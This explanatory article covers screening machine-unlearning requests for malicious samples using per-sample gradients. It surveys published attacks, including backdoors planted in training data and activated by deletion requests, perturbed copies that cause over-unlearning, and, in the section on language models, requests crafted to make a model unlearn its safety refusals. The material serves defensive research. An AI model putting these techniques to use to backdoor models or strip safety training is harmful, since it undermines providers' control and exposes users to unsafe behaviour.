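# Screening machine unlearning requests for suspicious samples with per-sample gradients

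## Unlearning requests and what a gradient says about a sample

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Deleting a record from a database does not change the model. Each record shifted the model's parameters (the numbers, often millions of them, that determine how it responds to an input) during training, and those shifts remain.

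Accepting unlearning requests lets outsiders alter a provider's model, and some of them may want to damage it. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) lists studies in which crafted requests caused errors on chosen inputs or activated a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger. One way to catch such requests is to compare the gradients of individual samples. A sample's gradient is a vector that describes how training on that sample would change the model's parameters. Samples of the same class tend to have similar gradients, so a provider can flag those whose gradients differ from the rest of their class.

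### Who asks, and for what

Privacy law is the best-known reason for an unlearning request. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in defined circumstances, have their data deleted. *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, a guide to Article 17 of the regulation, lists withdrawn consent among those circumstances and free expression among the exceptions. In September 2024, California amended its Consumer Privacy Act to specify that AI systems can contain personal information if they are capable of outputting it. The change took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the *California Legislative Session Roundup* by EPIC, a US privacy group. The amendment's reach is less clear, and *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, points out that it introduces ambiguities of its own.

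Other requests have nothing to do with privacy. *How secure is forgetting?*, a survey by Shafi K.P., Nicolazzo and colleagues that appeared online in November 2025, includes requests to remove mislabelled, outdated or biased data, as well as redundant samples that only make a model more complex.

Let $D$ be the training set. The forget set $D_f$ holds the samples named in an unlearning request, and the retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ holds the rest. A removal request is for deleting whole samples, while a modification request is for replacing them with corrected versions, such as a photograph without its noise or an email with the credit card number overwritten. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) argued for modification requests on practical grounds in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*. A leaked home address may appear in hundreds of posts, and deleting them all to remove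 one line reduces the model's accuracy unnecessarily.

Modification requests matter for security because the requester supplies new data. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2023), Qian, Zhao and colleagues focused their study of malicious requests on them, and observed that an attacker can give bad image quality or a privacy concern as the reason for the change.

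### Exact unlearning with SISA

Retraining from scratch on $D_r$ is the obvious way to unlearn, and it sets the standard for every other method. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) formalized this standard in *Machine Unlearning*. Two training runs on the same data give different parameters, because the starting values and the order of the data are random, so the definition compares probability distributions over models. Training on a sample and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution as never having trained on it. Methods that meet this definition are called exact.

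Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), achieves exact unlearning with less computation than a full retrain.

1. The provider splits the training set into $S$ separate shards, so that each sample sits in one shard only.
2. It trains one model per shard, with no exchange of information between them.
3. Within a shard it adds the data in $R$ slices and saves the parameters before each new slice.
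4. To classify an input it lets all the shard models vote.
5. When a request arrives, it retrains only the model whose shard holds the sample, starting from the last saved state that predates the sample's slice.

With $S$ shards of $R$ slices each, the best possible speed-up over full retraining for a single request is $(R+1)S/2$, or 510 for 20 shards of 50 slices. Measured gains were far smaller because multiple requests usually affect several shards. With that same division, Bourtoule and colleagues reported a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight requests on purchase data and 2.45 times for 18 requests on house-number images, with accuracy falling by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, the speed-up was 1.36 times, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained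 model reduced that drop to about two points.

Large requests defeat the scheme. Warnecke and colleagues calculated that with 20 shards, changing as few as 150 samples is enough to affect all of them. A given shard contains none of 150 randomly placed samples with probability $0.95^{150}$, or about 0.0005, so the chance that at least one of the 20 is unaffected is roughly 1%. Researchers still build on SISA. For example, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts it to deleting entire classes from image classifiers.

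Exact unlearning does not protect against a hostile modification request. It guarantees that the old sample's influence is gone, but the provider still trains on the replacement in that shard like any other data. Voting makes an attack somewhat harder, because an attacker needs a majority of the shard models to produce the desired output, three out of five in the main experiment of Qian and colleagues.

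### Loss and the per-sample gradient

Approximate unlearning skips the retraining and adjusts the existing parameters directly. To see how, one needs the loss and its gradient.

Write a sample as $z = (x, y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ its label, and collect the model's parameters in a vector $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_p)$. The loss $\ell(z, \theta)$ is a number that measures how badly the model does on that one sample. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which for a single correct label is

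$$\ell(z, \theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong.

The per-sample gradient is the vector of the loss's derivatives:

$$g(z) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z, \theta) = \left( \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_p} \right).$$

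Each entry of a sample's gradient is the rate at which the loss on that sample changes as one parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, which lowers the loss. In practice, training software averages gradients over a batch of samples and discards the individual ones, so a provider that wants per-sample gradients has to compute them separately. The gradient also depends on the parameters $\theta$, so the same photograph has a different gradient after the model is updated.

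### The first-order update

Warnecke and colleagues started from a question about weights. Suppose $Z$ is a set of training samples and $\tilde{Z}$ the corrected versions. Give the corrected samples a little weight in the training objective and take the same weight away from the originals. Which way do the best parameters move? Their first-order answer is

$$\theta_u = \theta^* + \tau \sum_{z \in Z} g(z) - \tau \sum_{\tilde{z} \in \tilde{Z}} g(\tilde{z}),$$

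where $\theta^*$ are the parameters before the request (the provider computes every gradient $g$ at these values), $\theta_u$ those after it, and $\tau$ a small constant, the unlearning rate. The provider subtracts the gradients of the corrected samples, just as in ordinary training, and adds back those of the originals, which is training in reverse. For a removal request $\tilde{Z}$ is empty and only the adding-back remains. That is one step of gradient ascent on the forget set, and Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, count gradient ascent among the most popular unlearning algorithms.

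The first-order update is attractive because it is fast. Warnecke and colleagues swapped labels between pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, then used unlearning to correct them. The update took about 10 seconds, while retraining took more than 15 minutes. It brought accuracy close to the original when 2,500 labels were wrong, but could not sufficiently undo the effect of 10,000 wrong labels.

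A second-order version replaces $\tau$ with the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to account for how the loss curves around $\theta^*$. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) gives the same correction for a single sample. The Hessian of a large network is too big to store, so people approximate it. Both versions use the per-sample gradients in the same way.

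The formula also shows how much the requester controls. The provider chooses $\tau$ and owns $\theta^*$, but the requester chooses which samples go into $Z$ and, in a modification request, also writes the contents of $\tilde{Z}$. Because the update is a sum, gradients that point the same way add up, and many small changes can together move the parameters far in a direction the requester chooses. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this with removal requests for images that had never been in the training set. An attacker with full access to the model, using requests of 10 to 100 images, reduced test accuracy on CIFAR-10 to as little as 3.6%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes.

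### Samples as points in gradient space

The first-order update depends on a sample only through its gradient. Two photographs that look alike can have very different gradients and so change the model differently, which makes inspecting the images a poor check. In most of their experiments, Qian and colleagues limited each malicious change to 8/255 of the full brightness range per pixel value, which is hard to see.

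Gradient space is the space in which each sample is a point whose coordinates are its per-sample gradient. Closeness there has a definite meaning. Take a small training step on sample $a$, so that $\theta' = \theta - \tau\, g(a)$. The loss on another sample $b$ then becomes, to a first approximation,

$$\ell(b, \theta') \approx \ell(b, \theta) - \tau\, g(a) \cdot g(b).$$

If the gradients of $a$ and $b$ point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a training step on $a$ also improves the model on $b$. If the gradients are perpendicular, the step doesn't change the model's performance on $b$, and if they point in opposite directions, it makes the model worse on $b$. When the gradients have nearly the same length and direction, swapping one sample for the other barely changes the update.

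An invented example with three photographs, all labeled "dog", shows what an odd sample's gradient looks like. To keep the vectors short, the example uses the gradient with respect to the model's three output scores, which equals the predicted probabilities minus the label (1 for dog, 0 for the other two classes).

| Photograph | Predicted dog / cat / bird | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.11 | (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02) |
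| B | 0.80 / 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.22 | (−0.20, 0.16, 0.04) |
| C | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.85 | 2.30 | (−0.90, 0.05, 0.85) |

A and B are 0.13 apart, and C is more than 1.0 from both. Training on A or B slightly raises the probability the model assigns to dog, mostly by lowering the probability of cat. Training on C pushes the model strongly toward labeling as a dog something it currently classifies as a bird.

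Qian and colleagues argue that to have a particular bird classified as a dog, an attacker needs replacement samples that together imitate the gradient the bird would have if it were labelled "dog". Such samples should look out of place among real dogs, and their defence relies on this. It describes each class by its medoids, which are centrally placed members of the class in gradient space, and treats outlying samples as suspicious.

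The argument has gaps. It covers only attacks on a chosen target, because someone who merely wants to make the model worse has no single gradient to imitate. Qian and colleagues also compute the gradients under the model after the request. If that model already classifies the bird as a dog with high confidence, the wrongly labelled bird has a small loss and a small gradient, and a sample that imitates this gradient need not stand out. Photograph C could also be an honest labelling mistake or just an unusual dog. An odd gradient is therefore a reason to inspect a sample, but only experiments can show how often inspection uncovers an attack.

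### When a provider can run the check

*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) divides an unlearning service into training, unlearning and post-unlearning phases, and sorts attacks by the phase in which they happen. A provider can screen samples in each phase.

Screening can start with the training data, before anyone relies on the model. At this stage the provider has every sample and label and can remove suspicious ones, but it cannot check replacement samples that have not been written yet. Poison already in the data may also have no visible effect yet. Liu and colleagues describe attackers who contribute harmful samples along with others that mask their effect, then later ask the provider to unlearn the masking samples.

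The natural time to run a membership check, which tests whether the samples were ever in the training set, is before carrying out the request. The simplest version keeps a table of hashes, short fingerprints that change when the file changes. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) assumes a provider that does this, grants that it stops removal requests for altered samples, and argues that an attacker can still do harm with genuine ones. In a modification request, the table can verify the original but not the replacement, which is new by design. Looser checks also do badly. Huang and colleagues tried six ways of verifying requests against attacks that altered real training images only slightly, and none filtered out the bad requests without also severely disrupting the handling of good ones. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) likewise warns that auditing the submitted forget set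 alone may not rule out a stealthy attack. A gradient check at this point would have to use the current parameters $\theta^*$, so it shows how training on the samples would change the model as it is now.

Qian and colleagues run their check after the update. The provider carries out the request, computes gradients under the new parameters $\theta_u$ for the samples of each class, including replacements, and then unlearns the samples whose gradients stand out. The provider doesn't have to refuse any request outright, which helps where people have a legal right to make one. However, this method requires a second round of unlearning, and the provider should keep the model from users until that is done, because the first round may have damaged it. Because gradients depend on the parameters, the result for a given sample can also differ from that of a check made before the update.

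## What harmful requests look like to a detector

Detecting a malicious unlearning request depends on which samples the attacker altered, if any, and whether they are in the request or in the retained training data. Research papers usually group these requests by the harm they do, which is of little use to a provider deciding where to look. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, for example, treats leaks of private data separately from backdoors and errors chosen by the attacker.

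None of the experiments below mapped the harmful samples in gradient space, so any claim about where they should lie is inferred from how the attack works.

### Altered replacements and unknown samples

In a modification request, the harmful samples are the replacements. A provider that has kept the originals can compare the two versions of each sample, but a difference is weak evidence of an attack, because an honest correction also changes the sample. The 2023 attack by Qian and colleagues uses modification requests. *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten attacks, including one that also uses such requests, with data updates crafted to make a classifier put inputs in the wrong class.

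The version of that paper submitted for review gives results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Before the request, the crafted updates had an attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended misbehaviour) of zero. After the model unlearned 5% of its training data, the rate was between 80% and 90%, depending on which of five unlearning methods the provider used. If Qian and colleagues are right, replacements that target a particular input should stand out in gradient space.

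Some requests name samples that the provider never trained on, as in the full-access attack by Huang and colleagues, which reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0.4%. The obvious sign is that the submitted file matches no stored record. The samples' gradients may also be unusual because the model was not trained on them, but a photograph of an ordinary dog can have a typical gradient even if it was not in the training data.

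### Requests that remove more than they appear to

In *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a cloud service that runs a model trained by another company and carries out unlearning requests. The service holds only a test set, so it cannot compare the samples users upload for unlearning with the originals. The attacker, who could query the model but not see inside it, uploaded slightly altered copies of their own training images to cause over-unlearning, in which the model loses more than it would by unlearning the original images.

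In the main experiment, the attacker requested that a CIFAR-10 classifier unlearn 400 photographs of airplanes. Before the request, the model correctly classified 87.8% of test airplanes. Unlearning the true photographs lowered this to 81.7%, while unlearning altered copies of them instead lowered it to about 29.5%. Unlearning 2,000 altered copies lowered it to about 2%.

People could not easily see the changes in the images. Overall accuracy was also a fairly weak signal, at 73.5% after unlearning 400 altered copies and 79.3% after an honest request. Measuring accuracy on each class separately would have revealed the damage immediately, and this matters more when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, altered copies lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.6 points more than an honest request did. But in one run, the model correctly classified only 2 of the 71 test apples it had previously got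 right, compared with 54 after honest unlearning.

A harmful request can also show up in the pattern of the model's errors. In one run, the attacker tried to steer the mistakes. Of the 878 test airplanes the model had previously recognized, it then classified 378 as cats, compared with five after an honest request of the same size.

The altered copies lie near a decision boundary, where the model gives two classes almost equal probability. A fourth invented dog photograph, D, illustrates the effect on the gradient. The attacker has altered D until the model gives probabilities of 0.50 to dog, 0.48 to cat and 0.02 to bird. Its loss is 0.69 and its gradient is (−0.50, 0.48, 0.02), which is 0.57 from the gradient of photograph A and 0.44 from that of B. D is therefore separate from the easy dogs, though less so than C. But an unaltered photograph of a cat-like dog would lie in the same place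 as D.

The service also has to decide what to compare these gradients with. It could use its test set, but a model fits its training data better than other data, so test images tend to have larger gradients. How much this matters depends on the model. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Hu and colleagues was right on 81.5% of training images and 79.8% of test images, so the test set would be a reasonable substitute for training data. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the figures were 96.3% and 56.6%. With more than four in ten test images misclassified, many innocent images would have large gradients, and the altered copies could be hard to tell apart from them.

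### Backdoors planted before the request

A model can already contain a weak or masked backdoor when the unlearning request arrives. The attacker contributes altered images during data collection and later uses unlearning to strengthen their effect. What the provider can find depends on whether the request includes the altered images or leaves them in the training data.

In one group of attacks, the unlearning request names the altered samples. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes planted images that carry correct labels, and camouflage that suppresses the backdoor until a request removes the camouflage. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a ten-class image set, the backdoor was dormant before unlearning and strongly active afterwards, across different unlearning algorithms. In these attacks, a provider has two chances to see altered samples, first in the training data and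 again in the request.

In Zhou and colleagues' attack, the attacker also plants samples and later requests their removal, but can choose the target after training. The planted samples form groups that push the parameters in widely separated directions, like the corners of a simplex, a triangle generalized to many dimensions. The attacker moves the model toward the target by having it unlearn samples from the right groups. On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate was 0% before the request and 88% to 92% after the model unlearned 5% of the data. The attacker needs to know a lot, including the architecture, the training process and the parameters at some point after training.

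Samples that push the model in such different directions should look unusual for their class. But they come in groups, so each has similar samples nearby, and a check for isolated points could miss them. The review version infers that the planted data is stealthy because, before the request, the success rate is zero and accuracy is fairly normal. Both measure the model's behaviour, so they are weak evidence about whether a detector would find the samples.

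In other attacks, the attacker requests the removal of only genuine samples and leaves the planted ones in the retain set. In *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) altered between 0.5% and 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images without changing their labels. Accuracy stayed close to a clean model's. The attacker then asked the provider to unlearn a selection of the attacker's unaltered images.

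The table shows the attack success rate when the attacker had contributed half of the training data.

| Share of images altered | Before the request | After removing chosen images | After removing random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 23.0% | 71.4% | 14.8% |
| 0.75% | 31.0% | 80.8% | 20.9% |
| 1% | 37.4% | 86.3% | 26.7% |

The most important result is in the last column. With the same trigger and number of deletions, random deletions weakened the backdoor, while chosen ones more than doubled its success. But choosing well requires a large pool of images. An attacker with a tenth of the training data reached only 45.0% to 58.4% success.

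Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025), in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, spread the trigger over several classes, so the model at first learned only a weak link between the trigger and the target class. About 5% of the training images carried the trigger, again with correct labels. After a request to unlearn unaltered images, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 28.3% to between 78.2% and 92.7%, depending on the unlearning method. The paper compares this favourably with the 45.0% of Liu, Wang and colleagues, but that figure comes from a run with only 0.5% altered images. The 5% attack therefore gives a provider ten times as many planted images to find.

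Arazzi and colleagues argue that no defence can fully prevent an attack whose forget set is clean. This is hard to dispute for a filter that checks requested samples one by one, because the altered samples are not in the request. They are still in the training data, where the provider can look for them. Arazzi and colleagues tried three defences aimed at the training phase. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a trigger tied to a single class, never flagged the true target class. Cognitive Distillation filtered out some of the altered images but left the attack's success rate at 88.6%. I-BAU, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes of any kind, was the most useful and lowered the rate to 59.4%.

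The design leaves one more trace, which none of the three defences checks for. The forget set contains the clean versions of images whose altered versions stay in the retain set, so a provider could search the retain set for near-duplicates of each requested sample. A match would only be a reason to look closer, because innocent near-duplicates are common in large image collections. Gradients may help less with the planted images themselves, since an image with a correct label and a faint trigger could easily have a gradient similar to those of the rest of its class.

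### When every sample is genuine

Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested an attack that uses no altered samples in either the training data or the unlearning request. The attacker contributes ordinary images, later asks the provider to unlearn some of them, and uses a trigger designed for the resulting model.

An attacker who had contributed 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set needed to remove 2.1% of the set, about 1,050 images, to reach an attack success rate of 72.3%. Accuracy on normal images fell from 91.0% to 87.1%. Removing the same number of random images gave a success rate of 1.8%. Honest requests from other users did little to weaken the attack. In another run, where the attacker had contributed 40% of the data, the success rate was still around 75% when 60% of the unlearned images came from other users. An attacker who could only query the model did worse, with a success rate as low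 as 22.3% when they guessed the wrong architecture.

In the version without planted samples, the comparison with random removal doesn't isolate the effect of the deletions, because the random baseline also used a random trigger. A carefully fitted trigger can fool many image classifiers without any unlearning, and the paper does not give this trigger's success rate on the model before the request. Some of the 72.3% may therefore come from the trigger rather than the deletions. The experiments with planted samples don't have this problem.

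Either way, a per-sample check has nothing to find. The images are real members of their class and should lie among the others in gradient space. The only thing unusual about them is the selection. Suppose the gradients of the training set have standard deviation $\sigma$ along some direction. The average gradient of $n$ randomly chosen samples will typically differ from the overall average by about

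$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which for 1,050 samples is roughly $0.03\,\sigma$. If the average of a request is off by $0.2\,\sigma$, that is more than six times the typical difference, even though a single sample at that distance would be entirely ordinary. A provider could test whole requests in this way.

Honest requests aren't random either, so they can also shift the average, as when somebody deletes all their holiday photographs or a hospital withdraws the scans from one faulty machine. A large shift would be a reason to test the updated model, and perhaps to ask why one contributor wants a thousand images removed at once, but it wouldn't be enough by itself to refuse the request.

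Other work points to harms that come from ordinary samples. Zhao, Qian and colleagues, in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, found that unlearning can make a model, especially one that had been robust, more vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are altered to cause mistakes. A request can also do harm without damaging the model. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, showed that for certain tasks, someone who controls only a few data points can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by issuing deletion requests. Their attack works even if the provider's unlearning exactly matches a full retrain, and no check on sample quality addresses it.

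### Text requests to language models

A language model's forget set is text, and unlearning it can damage the model's general usefulness or its safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous instructions. *Refusal Is Not an Option* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies requests that make a model unlearn its refusals. The attacker in that study can only send prompts to the model and read its answers.

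The experiments covered two open models, LLaMA and Phi, and four unlearning methods. LLaMA's harmfulness score rose by an average factor of 11, and Phi's rate of unsafe responses rose by a factor of 61.8. The researchers also attacked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Its score rose from 7.7 to 17.0 despite the service's safeguards, and the researchers reported the weakness to OpenAI.

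The texts submitted in harmful requests contain refusals, sometimes inside a passage that looks like a legitimate privacy or copyright request. Filters that checked only whether a text contained private details, false news or copyrighted material let through 93% to 100% of them. Song and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognize refusals, and it caught 92.7% on average over five sets of harmful requests. It caught all of the plain refusals and 84.7% of those mixed into false news. These figures measure recall, the share of harmful texts caught, so they don't show how many legitimate requests the classifier would reject.

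A gradient check would probably have trouble detecting the refusals. They are the model's own typical output, so the model gives them a high probability, and their loss and gradients should be small. They also resemble one another, so they are more likely to form a tight group than to be outliers. Free text has no class labels either, so a provider would first have to decide which other samples belong to the same class.

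Checking each request separately can also miss harm that builds up across requests. When Song and colleagues split the attack into requests of 30 texts each, the harm grew as the provider carried them out one after another. With one unlearning method, the model collapsed generally after seven rounds, so the damage went beyond its refusals. The attack still worked when mixed with ten times as many harmless texts, raising harmfulness by an average factor of 6.2.

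*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends the attack to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using requests designed to corrupt both the reasoning and the final answer. The paper states that there was no earlier work on malicious unlearning of language models, but this overlooks Song and colleagues. A provider can compare the written reasoning, as well as the answers, before and after an update.

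*From Anchors to Supervision* proposes that the requester supply only a minimal anchor, such as a person's name, and that the provider work out what the model should unlearn. An attacker then has no forget set to craft, but can still name a person or subject they have no right to remove. The provider must also decide how far the unlearning should reach.

### Where to look

| Kind of request | Where a trace could appear | Harmful samples in gradient space |
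|---|---|---|
| Altered replacements for training samples | Difference between the original and the replacement | Should stand out if they target one particular input |
| Samples never in the training set | No matching record in the training data | May stand out, but an ordinary unseen sample need not |
| Altered copies that remove more than the originals would | The uploaded copies, if the provider has the originals; per-class accuracy after the update | Apart from easy samples, close to honest difficult ones |
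| Planted samples whose removal activates a backdoor | Training data and request | May be unusual for their class, but can form groups |
| Genuine samples whose removal activates a planted backdoor | Altered samples in the retain set, possibly near-duplicates of the requested ones | Not in the request |
| Genuine samples with nothing planted | The selection as a whole; the model after the update | Among ordinary samples |
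| Text that weakens a language model | Wording of the request, records of earlier requests, the model's answers after the update | Probably small gradients in a tight group |

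## Computing gradients that can be compared

Whether a harmful sample stands out in gradient space depends partly on how the provider computes and compares the gradients. The provider has to choose a model version, a layer and a distance measure, and decide whether to compare all samples or only those with the same label.

In every case, the provider must keep the parameters fixed while it works through the samples. It should switch off dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, and any random cropping or flipping of images, because these give the same image a different gradient each time. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales values by the average of the current batch. For these networks, the provider should use stored averages so that a sample's gradient doesn't depend on the other samples in its batch.

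### Which version of the model

The request has not yet affected the original parameters $\theta^*$, so it cannot have changed the model in a way that hides its own samples. However, the model was not trained on the replacement samples, so a legitimate correction can have a larger gradient than its neighbours, as test images do.

Gradients computed at the updated parameters $\theta_u$ show how the samples relate to the model the provider is about to release. That model has already trained on the replacements, so their novelty has less effect on their gradients, but it may also have fitted a harmful replacement well enough to shrink its gradient. $\theta_u$ is a poor choice for the samples in a removal request because gradient ascent raises the loss on the whole forget set, so honest and malicious samples all tend to have large gradients. After a removal, it makes more sense to check the remaining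 data.

A provider that saved checkpoints (copies of the parameters at several points in training) can use those too. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, a method for estimating how much training on one sample changed the loss on another. Its practical version adds up dot products over checkpoints:

$$\sum_t \eta_t\; g_t(a) \cdot g_t(b),$$

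where $g_t$ is the gradient under checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ the learning rate at that point. TracIn measures influence and was not built to find outliers, but the same weights give a distance:

$$D(a,b)^2 = \sum_t \eta_t\, \lVert g_t(a) - g_t(b) \rVert^2.$$

With this distance, a sample that the final model has memorized can still be far from its class, because it was far away at an earlier checkpoint.

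*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that the ideal form of TracIn counts only the training steps that used the sample, so two identical samples almost certainly get different scores. The checkpoint version gives them the same score, which a screen needs. It loses some accuracy, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), because it evaluates gradients only at selected moments.

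Very early checkpoints are of little use because all samples have gradients of about the same length in the first iterations of training (Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2018, *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*). Each extra checkpoint also requires another pass over the data, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that people often use only the last one. The last checkpoint may not be the best single choice, however. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, got better results from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

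A checkpoint saved before an unlearning request is still influenced by the data the provider has since unlearned, so keeping it for later screening may defeat the purpose of an erasure request.

### The gradient at the output scores

The cheapest gradient to compute is the one with respect to the model's output scores, or logits. The earlier table of dog photographs used it without a derivation. Write the scores as $s_1, s_2, \dots$, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

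$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

If $c$ is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = -\log p_c = -s_c + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

Now differentiate with respect to $s_i$. The first term gives $-1$ if $i = c$ and 0 otherwise, which is $-y_i$ when $y$ is the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The second term gives $e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, which is $p_i$. Together,

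$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = p_i - y_i.$$

Take two samples that both have label 1. The model predicts $(0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$ for sample $a$ and $(0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$ for sample $b$. Their gradients are

$$(-0.1,\ 0.05,\ 0.05) \quad \text{and} \quad (-0.7,\ 0.6,\ 0.1),$$

and the distance between them is

$$\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.55^2 + 0.05^2} = \sqrt{0.665} \approx 0.82.$$

A provider can get these vectors by running the model forwards once, with no need to work back through the layers.

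### Letting the last layer stand in for the rest

The full gradient covers every layer. Katharopoulos and Fleuret showed why the last layer can sometimes replace it. In a simple network, the gradient with respect to the weights $W_l$ of layer $l$ is

$$\nabla_{W_l}\, \ell = \Delta_l\,(p - y)\; h_{l-1}^{\top},$$

where $h_{l-1}$ holds the values entering the layer and $\Delta_l$ is the matrix that carries the gradient back from the output scores. The length of this product is at most the product of the three lengths:

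$$\lVert \nabla_{W_l}\, \ell \rVert \le \lVert \Delta_l \rVert \, \lVert h_{l-1} \rVert \, \lVert p - y \rVert.$$

Let $\rho$ be the largest value of $\lVert \Delta_l \rVert \, \lVert h_{l-1} \rVert$ over all layers and samples. Adding up the $L$ layers gives

$$\lVert g(z) \rVert \le L \rho\, \lVert p - y \rVert.$$

Only $p - y$ still depends on the sample. The estimate is useful only if the other factors vary little between samples, and Katharopoulos and Fleuret argue that the usual ways of initializing and normalizing networks keep them similar. They tested this on a CIFAR-100 classifier. At intervals during training, they took 1,024 images and converted both the true gradient lengths and their estimates into sampling probabilities. The two were almost perfectly correlated, with a summed squared error of 0.002 over 16,384 points, compared with 0.017 when they used the loss instead. Their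 estimate was also more than ten times faster to compute than the true length.

A screen, however, needs the distance between two gradients, and this result concerns the length of one. *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* (2019) extends the bound to pairs:

$$\lVert g(a) - g(b) \rVert \le c_1 \lVert (p_a - y_a) - (p_b - y_b) \rVert + c_2.$$

The constant $c_2$ does not shrink when the two output gradients coincide. In the proof, it comes from a term that can be as large as twice $c_1$ times the length of one of the output gradients. With a term that large, the bound is no tighter than the sum of the two single-sample bounds. The bound still guarantees that two samples the model fits well have similar full gradients, since both gradients are short. It guarantees very little for badly fitted samples, which a screen is most likely to flag. *Not All Poisons are Created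 Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), whose defence compares last-layer gradients, omits the constant from its statement of the bound.

Suppose the model predicts $(0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$ for two photographs labelled "dog". One shows a dog with pointed, cat-like ears, and the other shows a dog lying on a kind of sofa that mostly appears in pictures of cats. The two photographs have identical output gradients, but training on the first would change the weights that respond to ears, while training on the second would change those that respond to sofas.

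The weights of the last layer are a compromise. Their gradient is $(p - y)\,h^{\top}$, where $h$ holds the features entering that layer, so two samples with the same $p - y$ are

$$\lVert p - y \rVert \, \lVert h_a - h_b \rVert$$

apart. For the two dogs, $\lVert p - y \rVert$ is 0.93, and if their features are a distance of 1 apart, so are their gradients, nearly. With ten classes and 512 features this gradient has 5,120 entries instead of ten. Papers use "last-layer gradient" for both versions, so it's worth checking which one a result refers to.

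Every layer's gradient has $p - y$ as a factor, and $p - y$ is close to zero when the model classifies an image correctly and with confidence. A planted image classified this way will have a small gradient whichever layer is chosen, and only using a different version of the model could change that.

Researchers disagree about which layers are most informative. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) recommends the first layer and argues against using the last layer's weights, because different examples share much of their logic there and so their gradients look alike. Vitel and Chhabra tested this on four language models, from RoBERTa-Large to Mistral 7B. They added noise to the training data of eight language tasks, removed the 30% of samples that each method rated least helpful, and retrained. With scores averaged in the usual way, the final classification layer was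 poor at separating noisy samples from clean ones. In the larger models, early and middle attention layers generally did best, and on Mistral the best layers beat the worst by 10 to 15%.

These results are tentative. On Llama-3.2 1B, no layer did better than removing samples at random. On Mistral, replacing the average with a voting scheme moved the classification layer from twelfth place to first for TracIn. Also, no attacker crafted the noise, and the methods rated each sample by its effect on validation data, which is a different task from finding outliers. Using every layer also has risks. *Towards Sustainable Learning* (2023) reports that choosing representative samples from full gradients is slow and gives poor subsets. For an image classifier, the last layer is a reasonable place to start, mostly because its gradients take little compute.

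### Comparing within a class

When two samples have the same label, it cancels out of the difference:

$$(p_a - y) - (p_b - y) = p_a - p_b.$$

Comparing the output-score gradients of samples in the same class is therefore the same as comparing their predicted probabilities. The distance of 0.82 between samples $a$ and $b$ is the distance between the model's predictions for them.

The distance between gradients from different classes depends partly on the labels. Two samples with identical predictions but different labels always have gradients $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, apart. Two confidently correct samples from different classes both have gradients near zero, so their gradients lie close together even if one sample shows a truck and the other a frog. The 2019 coresets paper therefore selects samples from each class separately. Its bounds for simpler models hold only for points with similar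 labels, and in its experiments, separate selection also helped neural networks.

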